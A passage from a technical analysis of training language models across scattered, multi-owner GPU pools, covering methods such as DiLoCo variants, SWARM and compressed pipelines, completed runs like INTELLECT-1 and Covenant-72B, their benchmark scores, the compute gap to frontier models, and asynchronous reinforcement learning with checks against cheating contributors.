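Google owned all of these chips and ran them on its own network under a single scheduling system, and the researchers decided when the temporary learners would come and go. Douillard presents the method as a way to use idle chips wherever they are, and the experiment supports him for a company that owns many data centres. Someone renting from dozens of owners would also have to deal with machines that disappear without notice, unfamiliar software and network connections shared with other customers. The simulated failures struck at random, so they don't cover one owner withdrawing many machines at once.

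### Different speeds and different makers

For a test of mixed hardware, Google put four learners on TPU v5p chips and four on another generation (v6e in the table of results, v5e in the paper's text). The slowest learner ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of artificial variation. It then trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens under three rules:

| Rule | Goodput | Text | Images |
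|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, no learner waited, but the model was much worse. The synchroniser usually merged one learner at a time and took an outer step on that learner's result alone, so the learners' errors did not average out. A short wait fixed this without reducing speed.

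A speed gap of 18% is small for the surplus market, where an H100 can be several times as fast as an older card. Each learner can have its own batch size, so a slow pool could process fewer tokens per step, but it would then have a lower weight in the merge. Google did not test this with large differences in speed.

Chips from different makers are also hard to combine because their communication software is not designed to work together. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight AMD MI325Xs and trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters across both. They split each model into two pipeline stages, one per maker, and gave the slightly slower AMD chips fewer layers (15 of 32 for the 8-billion-parameter model). Data passed between the two makers' chips only at the boundary between the stages. Exchanges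 among many GPUs at once, which are much harder to make compatible, stayed within each server.

The mixed system reached 98.2% of the Nvidia server's speed with the larger model and 94.4% with the smaller, apparently counted per GPU. The AMD server alone was only 3% to 8% slower than the Nvidia one, so the experiment mainly tested compatibility. Mixing the servers reduced speed by about 0.5% in one case and 2% in the other, compared with the average of the two. Hu and colleagues ran 500 training steps over fast network cards and reported that training often hung during development. They also warned that a badly chosen split can make the mixed system slower than its slowest server.

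Scattered pools could avoid most of this work if each pool holds a whole replica and contains one maker's chips. The pools then need only a common format for their parameter changes. The difficulty returns when a replica has to span several pools.

### Splitting a model over slow links

A learner in Decoupled DiLoCo must hold the entire model. Machines too small for that have to share a replica, usually with pipeline parallelism.

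An ordinary pipeline stops when any stage fails and runs at the pace of its slowest stage. SWARM, a system that Ryabinin and colleagues built in 2023, puts several machines on every stage. For each slice of the batch, a scheduling program picks whichever machine at the next stage has spent the least time working so far, so faster machines receive more slices. If a machine doesn't respond, the program sends the slice to another machine with the same layers. Every few minutes, a machine from the least busy stage moves to the busiest stage and downloads that stage's parameters.

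The team tried this for about four weeks on 400 T4s, low-power data-centre GPUs that a public cloud rented out cheaply and could take back at any time. Their connections carried less than 200 Mbps. The model had 1.01 billion parameters but used each set of parameters for 16 successive layers, so it needed as much arithmetic as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. It learned about as fast per step as a copy trained with ordinary data parallelism on 128 A100s.

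Slow links held back the faster GPUs more. In a separate speed test with the same design, the T4s reached 92% of their speed on a perfect network, and a group of 56 A100s reached 66%. With ordinary layers that don't share parameters, these figures fell to 46% and 32%. The T4 result for ordinary layers fits the slowdown Long cited. The two groups together processed 27.3 samples a second with shared layers, about 79% of the sum of their separate speeds, so SWARM could use mixed hardware but wasted some of its capacity.

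Network delay also left GPUs idle more of the time. At 500 Mbps, GPUs running layers as wide as GPT-3's were busy 82% of the time with no added delay and 60% with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. For a much smaller model, the share fell from 18% to 3%.

Moving machines between stages helped keep the pipeline fast. In a simulation, the team replayed 32 hours of its records of T4s joining and leaving. Without such moves, the pipeline had fallen to 45% of its best possible speed by the last hour. When the system checked every five minutes whether to move machines, the pipeline was still at 89%.

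### Compressing what passes between layers

SWARM sent 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which only halves the traffic. Compressing much further is harder in a pipeline than in DiLoCo. A DiLoCo replica can use error feedback to correct its rounding errors in later rounds. A pipeline sends activations, which are the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next. An error in an activation passes through all the remaining layers, and *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can grow exponentially with depth. In the paper's experiments, keeping only the largest values, rounding and other standard methods all failed to train a model at or near hundredfold compression.

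The team, from Pluralis, found a way to send far fewer numbers and still reconstruct the activations exactly. The method, known as Protocol Models, relies on the fact that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. The total for a token starts as x₀, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. After several layers, it is

x = x₀ + (the sum of all the layers' outputs so far)

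Suppose the list has d numbers, but every layer can add only combinations of the same k directions. The sender then needs to transmit only k amounts, one for each direction. The receiver already has the token, so it looks up x₀ and rebuilds the total. If d is 3 and the only permitted direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a token that starts at (5, 1, 2) might reach (11, 9, 2). The sender transmits the number 10, and the receiver adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (5, 1, 2). Ramasinghe and colleagues used 40 directions for lists of 4,096 numbers, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. The gradients sent back through the pipeline are compressed in the same way.

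The team changed the AdamW optimiser slightly to keep the layers within the permitted directions. They also turned the set of directions a little every 500 steps, towards gradients that had fallen outside it.

The results were close to those of ordinary training:

| Model | GPUs | Slow link | Speed with compression | Speed without compression | Speed on a fast network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 million parameters | 8 | not given | 22,000 tokens/s | 871 tokens/s | 22,500 tokens/s |
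| 2 billion parameters | 8 A10G | 80 Mbps | 592 tokens/s | 36 tokens/s | 603 tokens/s |
| 8 billion parameters | 64 L4, in four regions | 60–350 Mbps | about the same as on a fast network | 13 times slower | – |

The 640-million-parameter model gives the best evidence on quality, because it trained on 12 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. It reached a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for the uncompressed version. The 2-billion-parameter runs lasted only 12 hours and, at 592 tokens a second, covered about 26 million tokens, less than a thousandth of a full training run for a model of that size. Each of their GPUs also did only about 10¹² useful FLOP per second, even on the fast network, so there was plenty of time for transfers, which would not be the case with H100s.

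The method loses nothing in transmission, but it restricts each layer to changing only 40 of 4,096 directions. Ramasinghe and colleagues justified this restriction by showing that AdamW tends to concentrate a layer's output in a few directions anyway. Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, found that this depends on the optimiser. Models trained with Muon, which learned faster in their tests, used many more directions, so their output could be compressed less. A developer who switched from Muon to AdamW to improve compression would lose some of that speed. However, *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) reports that activations still concentrate substantially under modern optimisers, in tests that used Muon on a 150-million-parameter model split into four stages.

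Aboudib and colleagues at Macrocosmos, another company that develops decentralised training, let the model learn its own compression. A small network at the end of one stage shortens each list of numbers, and another at the start of the next stage expands it. Earlier designs trained badly because they compressed the whole running total. The new one passes part of the total on unchanged, and the team reported 128-fold compression without a significant loss in learning speed.

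Pluralis has also used its method in a public run on scattered machines. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites this run as evidence that pipeline training over slow links is now well established. That claim is too strong for frontier training, because the controlled comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters.

### DiLoCoX at 107 billion parameters

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 107-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these experiments, on 160 Nvidia A800s with 40 gigabytes of memory each. They divided every replica into pipeline stages, so each GPU stored only its own layers and its part of the inner and outer optimisers. After 125 inner steps, each GPU merged its part of the model with the matching parts of the other replicas. The replicas trained through the next round during this exchange and applied its result one round late. To send less data,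 the team also simplified each matrix of changes to about half its original size and sent the values in 4 bits.

| Version | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

The full method was 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism at 1 Gbps, but its loss was 4.20 instead of 3.90. That difference is large, since it means a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49, though Qi and colleagues called it negligible. Most of the increase came from compression, as removing it brought the loss down to 4.02.

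The baseline is also very weak, because nobody would run ordinary data parallelism for a model of this size at 1 Gbps. The paper gives no speed for the same GPUs on a fast network. At 3,728 tokens a second, each A800 did about 1.5 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second, around 5% of its peak. Training the model on 20 tokens per parameter at that speed would take 18 years.

The team also created the slow link artificially, using software to limit traffic between replicas to 1 Gbps. They didn't limit traffic between pipeline stages. The experiment therefore shows that DiLoCo can work with replicas that are themselves pipelines, but not that a pipeline of this size can run over slow links.

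### Joining small pools into one replica

Pipelines between pools might help even where memory isn't the main problem, because they reduce the number of replicas. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica of a ten-trillion-parameter model would fill about four pools of 512 H100s, so the 283 pools would form 70 groups, each holding one replica. Under Epoch AI's rule, training with 70 replicas takes 2.3 times as much computation as training with one, compared with 3.0 times for 283.

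Pools would have to compress their pipeline traffic about 6.5 times, far less than the hundredfold compression Pluralis has achieved in small models. To process 83 trillion tokens in 100 days, each group has to handle about 137,000 tokens a second. If the layers are 24,576 numbers wide, a pool in the middle of a group must send about 108 Gbps at 16 bits per number. Its line carries 25 Gbps, and synchronisation between the groups would fill about a third of that, assuming 4-bit values and an exchange of every fragment once per 100 steps. Rounding the pipeline traffic to 4 bits would shrink it only fourfold, so the pool would need further compression to fit it into the remaining capacity.

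Failures would disrupt training more. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a group of four pools would lose one about once a day. The other three would then sit idle unless, as in SWARM, a pool with the same layers in another group could take on the failed pool's work. That pool would then serve both groups, each at roughly half speed.

None of these experiments combined compressed pipelines between pools with DiLoCo between groups of pools, and none used more than 16 learners. Only the T4 run depended on machines that an outside owner could withdraw, and those all came from one public cloud. No test included chips that silently produced wrong results.

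## Completed pretraining runs on scattered machines

A few companies have pretrained language models on machines that belonged to many owners and communicated over the internet. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These runs had to handle problems that don't arise in tests on a company's own chips, such as unreliable connections and participants who might cheat. Hardly any had a matching run in a single cluster, so they are better evidence about how to operate such runs than about the quality of the resulting models.

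### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, a start-up, completed the first run of this kind to reach 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes training the model on a trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty sponsors supplied servers of eight H100s in North America, Europe and Asia. The run began with four servers and peaked at 14, or 112 GPUs. Prime Intellect chose the participants, so it had less reason to worry about cheating.

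Each server held a whole replica and trained with DiLoCo. It took 100 inner steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its parameter changes in 8-bit form over links of 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps. The time for an exchange depended on where the servers were:

| Location of servers | Median exchange | Share of time computing | Share of H100 peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | – | 100% | 43.3% |
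| United States | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The scattered GPUs ran at nearly as high a share of their peak speed as GPUs in a large cluster. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of scattered training, reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run reached 38–43% of peak speed on 16,000 H100s.

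However, these percentages cover only the normal cycle of computing and exchanging. The team reached step 74,700 about 80% of the way through training, which implies a total of about 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, computing took about 25 of the run's 42 days, so goodput was only about 60%. Even at 7.8 minutes each, exchanges would have taken only five of the other 17 days. The rest presumably went on restarts, repeated work and pauses.

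Some of the pauses were deliberate, because the team stopped training on all the other servers while a new one downloaded the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The software allowed the others to keep training during the download, but when they did, the new server's loss briefly jumped. The pauses were tolerable because new servers joined only every few days.

The system handled departures more easily when servers left one at a time. Servers sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any that sent none for six. But when four of 12 servers left at once, training became less stable and the team went back to a checkpoint. Surplus machines could well drop out several at a time.

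A fast connection could also become slow for no apparent reason, and because the servers passed data around a ring, one slow link delayed them all. A background program kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that their virtual private network, which encrypted the traffic, had become a bottleneck between continents.

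### Consilience 40B and the Pluralis models

In 2025, Nous Research, another start-up, used DeMo to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. DeMo sends only the strongest components of each update. According to *Covenant-72B*, participants again needed approval, and the model had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. That much training takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times as much as INTELLECT-1 used.

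Psyche is Nous Research's training network, coordinated by programs on the Solana blockchain. The company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the Consilience run as proof that training over the internet works at this size and announces a move "from provability to performance", starting with small runs to find a better mix of training data. Psyche Foundation, which publishes the models, last updated its 40-billion-parameter checkpoints in August 2025 and then began adding 4-billion-parameter models. Consilience is therefore better described as a long run that its developer moved on from than as a finished product.

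Pluralis, which uses compressed pipelines to split one model among many machines, has trained two models similar in size to INTELLECT-1. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other, trained through a network of volunteers, has 7.5 billion. Ordinary training would need about 120 gigabytes of memory to hold the volunteer-trained model's state, far more than a gaming card has, so the volunteers could take part only because each machine stored just a few layers.

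Epoch AI includes the 8-billion-parameter model in a group of runs that used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which looks too high. Even the lower figure would mean training on about 1.25 trillion tokens. That would take the 64 low-power L4 GPUs in Pluralis' published experiment three months at their theoretical peak speed, or more than seven months at 40% of it. The model probably used much less computation than INTELLECT-1.

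### Covenant-72B

The largest finished run produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Training used about 1.1 trillion tokens and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with a server of at least eight B200s could join without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point.

Participants trained with SparseLoCo, sending one in 64 of their parameter changes every 30 steps. They uploaded these changes to a commercial storage service, and the other participants downloaded them from there. Computing took 20 minutes per round and everything else took 70 seconds, so the machines spent 94.5% of their time computing.

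Letting in strangers required a way to detect useless or dishonest work. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. A program called a validator does the checking:

1. It runs quick tests on every participant, for instance to see whether their copy of the model is up to date.
2. It applies a sample of the submitted updates, one at a time, and measures how much each lowers the model's loss on a small batch of text.
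3. It compares the improvement on data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. An honest update should help more with the assigned data. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
4. It keeps a running ranking, because one round's scores are noisy, and picks up to 20 updates to merge.

Before merging, the system also rescales each update towards the median size, so that no single participant can dominate the result.

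On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 16.9 after these checks, so about 31% of the work never reached the model. Some of the unused work was poor or suspect, but Covenant AI also kept more participants than it needed so that a replacement was always ready. The scattered pools in the worked example would also need some reserve.

The 94.5% figure is also a poor measure of how much of the GPUs' computing capacity was used. In a 20-minute round, each participant processed 30 batches of about 393,000 tokens. That works out to 5.3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per B200, roughly a quarter of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas INTELLECT-1's H100s reached 36–41%. The fixed length of the rounds may partly explain the lower rate, since fast servers that finished early had to wait.

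The paper's stated link speeds are also hard to reconcile with an overhead of 70 seconds. At its limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, uploading one update of about 2 gigabytes would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. An overhead of 70 seconds is possible if the limits applied to each of a server's eight GPUs, which store separate parts of the model. In that case each participant needed about 4 Gbps, which is a good business connection and far more than most homes have.

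Open participation affected training in other ways. For a while, fewer people took part than expected, so the run needed more steps to reach its planned number of tokens. The team extended the schedule by holding the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps. Later, progress stalled until the team reduced the size of the outer step. An open network makes a run's length and cost harder to predict, and a developer paying for a frontier run would want to know both in advance.

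### Larger models and longer distances

Covenant-72B appears to have kept its record through December 2026, although several projects have used larger models or announced plans to. The largest model used was DiLoCoX's, with 107 billion parameters, but that experiment stopped after 4,000 steps. 0G, the company promoting DiLoCoX, calls it a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model people can download and use. In April 2026, after a governance crisis on the network that had trained Covenant-72B, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a far larger model there.

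Macrocosmos came closer in 2026 with Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the company split each of three replicas into 16 pipeline stages, with one A100 per stage. The 48 GPUs were in five American data centres, with median speeds of 856 Mbps up and 1,322 Mbps down. Compression cut the data passed between stages 64-fold.

Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. By then the model had seen 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, and used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the run's average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years. The test does show that a pipeline of this length can work across real internet links, which the DiLoCoX experiment did not show.

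Cruz reports that Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of the same GPUs in one data centre, but this excludes the 22 minutes the replicas spent synchronising after every 100 minutes of training. Including that time lowers the figure to about 53%. The replicas took only about ten steps between synchronisations. Cruz expects that taking a hundred would remove most of this overhead without harming the model, but no one has yet tested this on a model of this size.

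Cruz's main argument for pipelines is that they let more people take part. In Covenant-72B, every participant had to store the whole model, so the model could be no larger than the smallest permitted server could hold. That server cost about $50 an hour, which Cruz thinks made open participation largely theoretical. An Orion replica cost $20 an hour, and a person could join with one GPU at $1.25 an hour.

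He is right about the cost of joining, but pipelines did not make computation cheaper. Based on the published speeds and prices, a dollar bought an hour of computation at about 8 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second in Covenant-72B and about 7 × 10¹³ in Orion-100B, including synchronisation. The advantage of pipelines would come from using cheap machines that could not join Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos has not yet run a model of this size on mixed GPUs, on machines that owners can take back, or with untrusted participants.

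In November 2026, Core Automation trained a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on two dissimilar clusters 9,000 miles apart. The connection between them ran at 25 Gbps, the same speed as in the worked example of 283 pools. If each cluster held a full replica of the model, sending every parameter change in 16-bit form would take about 20 seconds. The distance adds at least 72 milliseconds of signal delay in fibre, which is small compared with the transfer time.

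The run is a useful example of the kind of link that surplus data-centre GPUs might have, but it used only two clusters, which avoids the loss of quality that comes with many replicas. It is also unlikely to have used more computation than Covenant-72B. To match Covenant-72B, it would have needed 2.5 trillion tokens even if every parameter were active on every token, or 25 trillion if the model were a mixture of experts with a tenth of its parameters active.

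CrowdGPT, from December 2026, is at the opposite end of the range and uses consumers' own machines. Macrocosmos's similar project, Train at Home, uses the same technology as Orion-100B on smaller models. Cruz acknowledges that it needs more work before its speed and results are acceptable.

### How good the models are

Covenant AI used the same method to test its own model, the two earlier models trained on scattered machines, and three centrally trained models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and guessing gives a score of 25%. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. The last column shows the average score across these and five other tests.

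| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Scattered | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Scattered | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Scattered | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

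Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less computation. This is the best result for scattered training so far, and it shows that such training need not produce a bad model at this scale. Scattered training may still be considerably less efficient, however. Under Epoch AI's rule, 17 replicas would waste the equivalent of about 40% of the computation, and a better choice of training text could hide a loss of that size. Covenant AI notes that the models differ in data, recipe and number of tokens. It attributes Covenant-72B's lower scores on some tests to those differences, but they may also explain its higher scores.

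The results were more uneven after both models were trained further as chatbots. Covenant-72B scored 63.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0 for K2's chatbot, but it led by 26.3 to 19.1 on harder competition problems. Covenant-72B's chatbot training took place outside the scattered network and used different data from K2's, so these scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of scattering.

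INTELLECT-1 looks weaker. In its developers' own tests, it scored 37.5 on MMLU, while the original LLaMA-13B, which was more than a year older and took only about 30% more computation, scored 46.9. INTELLECT-1 beat several other models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on MMLU, but most of those did better on HellaSwag. This pattern is probably due in part to its training text, which was mostly educational web pages and code. Epoch AI placed its overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time with similar training computation, which suggests that training on scattered machines reduced its ability only slightly.

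Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using five times the computation, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Scattered training may not be the cause, because the tested version was a checkpoint from a run that Nous Research had moved on from. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, by contrast, both finished with a stage of lower learning rates and better data, which can make a large difference to test scores.

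Separating these explanations would require a second run that trained the same model on the same data in one cluster, which would double the cost at full scale. Developers have tried cheaper comparisons. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* compared an early version of Covenant-72B with K2 checkpoints at similar stages of training and concluded that it was on target. This comparison accounts for the different run lengths but not the different data. Covenant AI also compared its method with ordinary training on the same data, but only in small experiments.

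Nous Research trained two matched versions of Hermes 4.3, one in the usual way and one across 24 machines on Psyche. It reports that the scattered run was stable and processed 144,000 tokens a second. However, this was further training of an existing model that had already learned most of what it knows.

All of these reports come from companies that promote scattered training and could choose which runs to publish. Failures tend to come out later, if at all. Cruz mentions that Macrocosmos first opened its network to everyone in June 2025, planning to train a 15-billion-parameter model, and that the network collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. The company then ran more than 700 experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model before trying anything larger. A list of successful runs would leave out that year of work, which is important for judging how easily others could repeat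 the runs.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his AI research newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which it matched or approached, date from those earlier years.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models. Covenant-72B, which was still in training then, finished with about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4, so the gap did not change. Its total is about 2,700 times smaller than the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov estimates for the largest models of 2026.

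Epoch AI also found that the compute used in scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, scattered runs would catch up in five and a half years. But their growth rate is high largely because they started so small. Their compute grew 600,000-fold in total, so the 2020 runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under an hour.

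Recent growth has been much slower. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the training compute of the largest completed run rose eightfold, or about fivefold a year, which is roughly the same rate as the frontier. If nothing larger has finished since, the rate up to December 2026 is a little under threefold a year, and scattered training is falling behind. Two record runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one big project could change it, but they don't support a rate of twentyfold a year.

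Epoch AI also compared the largest active network with the largest data centres. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier site. Covenant AI's later paper implies a much lower speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶, based on an average of 16.9 participants and the published batch sizes. At Epoch AI's figure, the whole run would have taken six days, but its rounds add up to about 80 days.

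With the lower speed and current sites, the gap becomes much larger:

| Compared with Covenant-72B's network | Useful FLOP per second | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's frontier site, December 2025 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 4,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra's GPUs, about 250,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 2,000 |
| Colossus 2, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 9 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed. GPT-6 Astra is the fairest comparison because all its GPUs ran a single job.

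Covenant-72B merged the work of at most 20 participants per round. If each had the minimum of eight B200s, together they had at most 160 GPUs, with about as much computing power as 400 H100s. INTELLECT-1 had 112 H100s and Orion-100B had 48 older A100s. Each of these runs therefore used less computing power than one of the 283 pools in the worked example. One of the underused clusters that Cheah described could have done any of these runs alone, over a fast network and without compression.

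Marin, an open research project, shows how much a modest cluster can do. In August 2026 it began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks, or 792 GPUs, and is planned to total 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. That is almost six times Covenant-72B's total, planned to take about three months. In September, Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reported that the run was going "almost boringly well".

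So far, scattered runs have used less hardware than an ordinary research project can get in one place. They have shown that 10 to 20 servers can train a useful model over the internet, but they haven't shown that hundreds of pools can. At the speed of Covenant-72B's network, a run of Grok 4's size would take more than 200 years.

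## Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Scattered pools of GPUs must keep exchanging updates during pretraining, but mostly not during reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, takes most of the machine time. Each machine that generates rollouts needs a copy of the model and some tasks, but doesn't need to exchange anything with the other generators. Only the trainer, the group of GPUs that updates the model's parameters, needs fast links.

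Generation is slow because a model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. The trainer, by contrast, can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once. Epoch AI notes that generation therefore takes more GPU-hours than the backward pass, although the backward pass involves twice as much arithmetic.

Generators also need far less memory than the trainer. They use 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision, or half a byte at 4-bit, plus some working space. Even at 16 bits, a server with eight H100s can generate rollouts with a model of about 250 billion parameters, about six times the size of the largest model it can train.

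### How asynchronous reinforcement learning works

In the simplest arrangement, the generators sit idle while the trainer updates the model, and the trainer sits idle while they generate. Asynchronous reinforcement learning keeps both busy by letting the generators use a model that is a few versions old:

1. The trainer sends out a new version of the parameters. Generators keep working with their old version until the download finishes.
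2. Each generator takes a task, writes a group of attempts at it (often 16) and labels them with the version it used.
3. A program scores each attempt, for instance by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. A success scores 1 and a failure 0.
4. A filter removes rollouts that are too old, and groups in which every attempt got the same score.
5. The trainer compares each score with its group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely, which gives the next version.

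If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group because no attempt scores above or below the average. Removing these groups means generating more rollouts for each update, so the generators do an even larger share of the work.

Training suffers when rollouts come from a version of the model that is too old. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rollouts up to four steps old, and its scores rose as fast as in synchronous training. In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) got similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model at up to six steps, but training became unstable at eleven. The safe limit depends on the method. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's judgement of its output, tolerates little lag.

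### How long new parameters take to arrive

If sending a new version of the model takes D minutes, generating a batch of rollouts takes G minutes and one training step takes T minutes, the rollouts are ready about (D + G) / T steps after the trainer sent that version. A distant pool can keep up only if this delay stays within the safe limit.

Until recently, each new version meant sending generators the whole model, even though reinforcement learning changes very few of the parameters they use. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that one step changed about 1% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model and under 3% in every other model they measured, including one with 72 billion parameters.

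Rounding explains most of this. Reinforcement learning typically moves each parameter by about 0.000001 per step, a hundredth as far as pretraining does. A typical parameter is around 0.02 in size, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small moves add up, but at each step only about one parameter in 120 rounds to a different 16-bit number. The trainer can send only the changed parameters, and the generators can rebuild the new version of the model exactly.

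Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives figures for a model of about a trillion parameters. The full file is 1,024 gibibytes and the average set of changes is 20.3, or 2%. The table applies the same 2% to a smaller and a larger model, both in 16-bit form:

| Parameters | Full model, 1 Gbps | Full model, 25 Gbps | Changes only, 1 Gbps | Changes only, 25 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
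| 32 billion | 8.5 minutes | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | under 1 second |
| 1 trillion | 2.4 hours | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 10 trillion | 44 hours | 1.8 hours | 53 minutes | 2 minutes |

Suppose a training step and the generation of a batch each take 25 minutes. Sending all the weights of a ten-trillion-parameter model over a 25 Gbps line would make the rollouts 5.3 steps old, close to the limit in Song and colleagues' tests. Sending only the changes would make them 1.1 steps old. The same line was a serious obstacle to pretraining across the 283 pools of the worked example, but it is more than fast enough to send these changes.

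Slow transfers can also be offset with more machines. Song and colleagues derived a rule for how many rollouts the generators must produce per minute to keep the trainer busy:

rate = κR / (κT − D)

R is the number of rollouts per training step, and κ is the number of steps between the versions the trainer sends out. With 25-minute steps, a new version sent every two steps (κ = 2) and a delivery time of 25 minutes, the job needs twice as many generators as it would with instant delivery.

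### INTELLECT-2 and untrusted machines

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, did this with strangers' machines in spring 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through a good deal of reinforcement learning. The trainer ran on a cluster the company trusted, while anyone could contribute machines as generators. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines and, in December 2025, called the project the largest decentralised run of this kind.

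Each round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 tasks in mathematics or programming. Jaghouar and colleagues sent out the full 62 gigabytes of parameters through relay servers, which took 14 minutes at about 590 Mbps. In the run with shorter answers, it took another 22 minutes to get enough checked rollouts. The total of 36 minutes was about 1.6 times the 22 minutes the trainer needed per round, so the team trained on rollouts two rounds old, and the trainer rarely had to wait. Generators did 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer.

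Strangers might stop early, pick easy tasks or use a smaller model to save money. The main defence was TOPLOC. As each machine generates text, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slows it by only about 1%. Trusted machines then run a random sample of the finished text through the correct model and compare fingerprints. They can process all the tokens at once, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating.

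Other checks covered cheating that fingerprints would miss:

- A rollout had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%, so that nobody could cut answers short.
- The checkers looked at how probable the chosen tokens were under the correct model. If a small model writes the text and the large one only makes the fingerprints, too many tokens are improbable.
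- A formula based on the machine's address and the round number decided which tasks it got.

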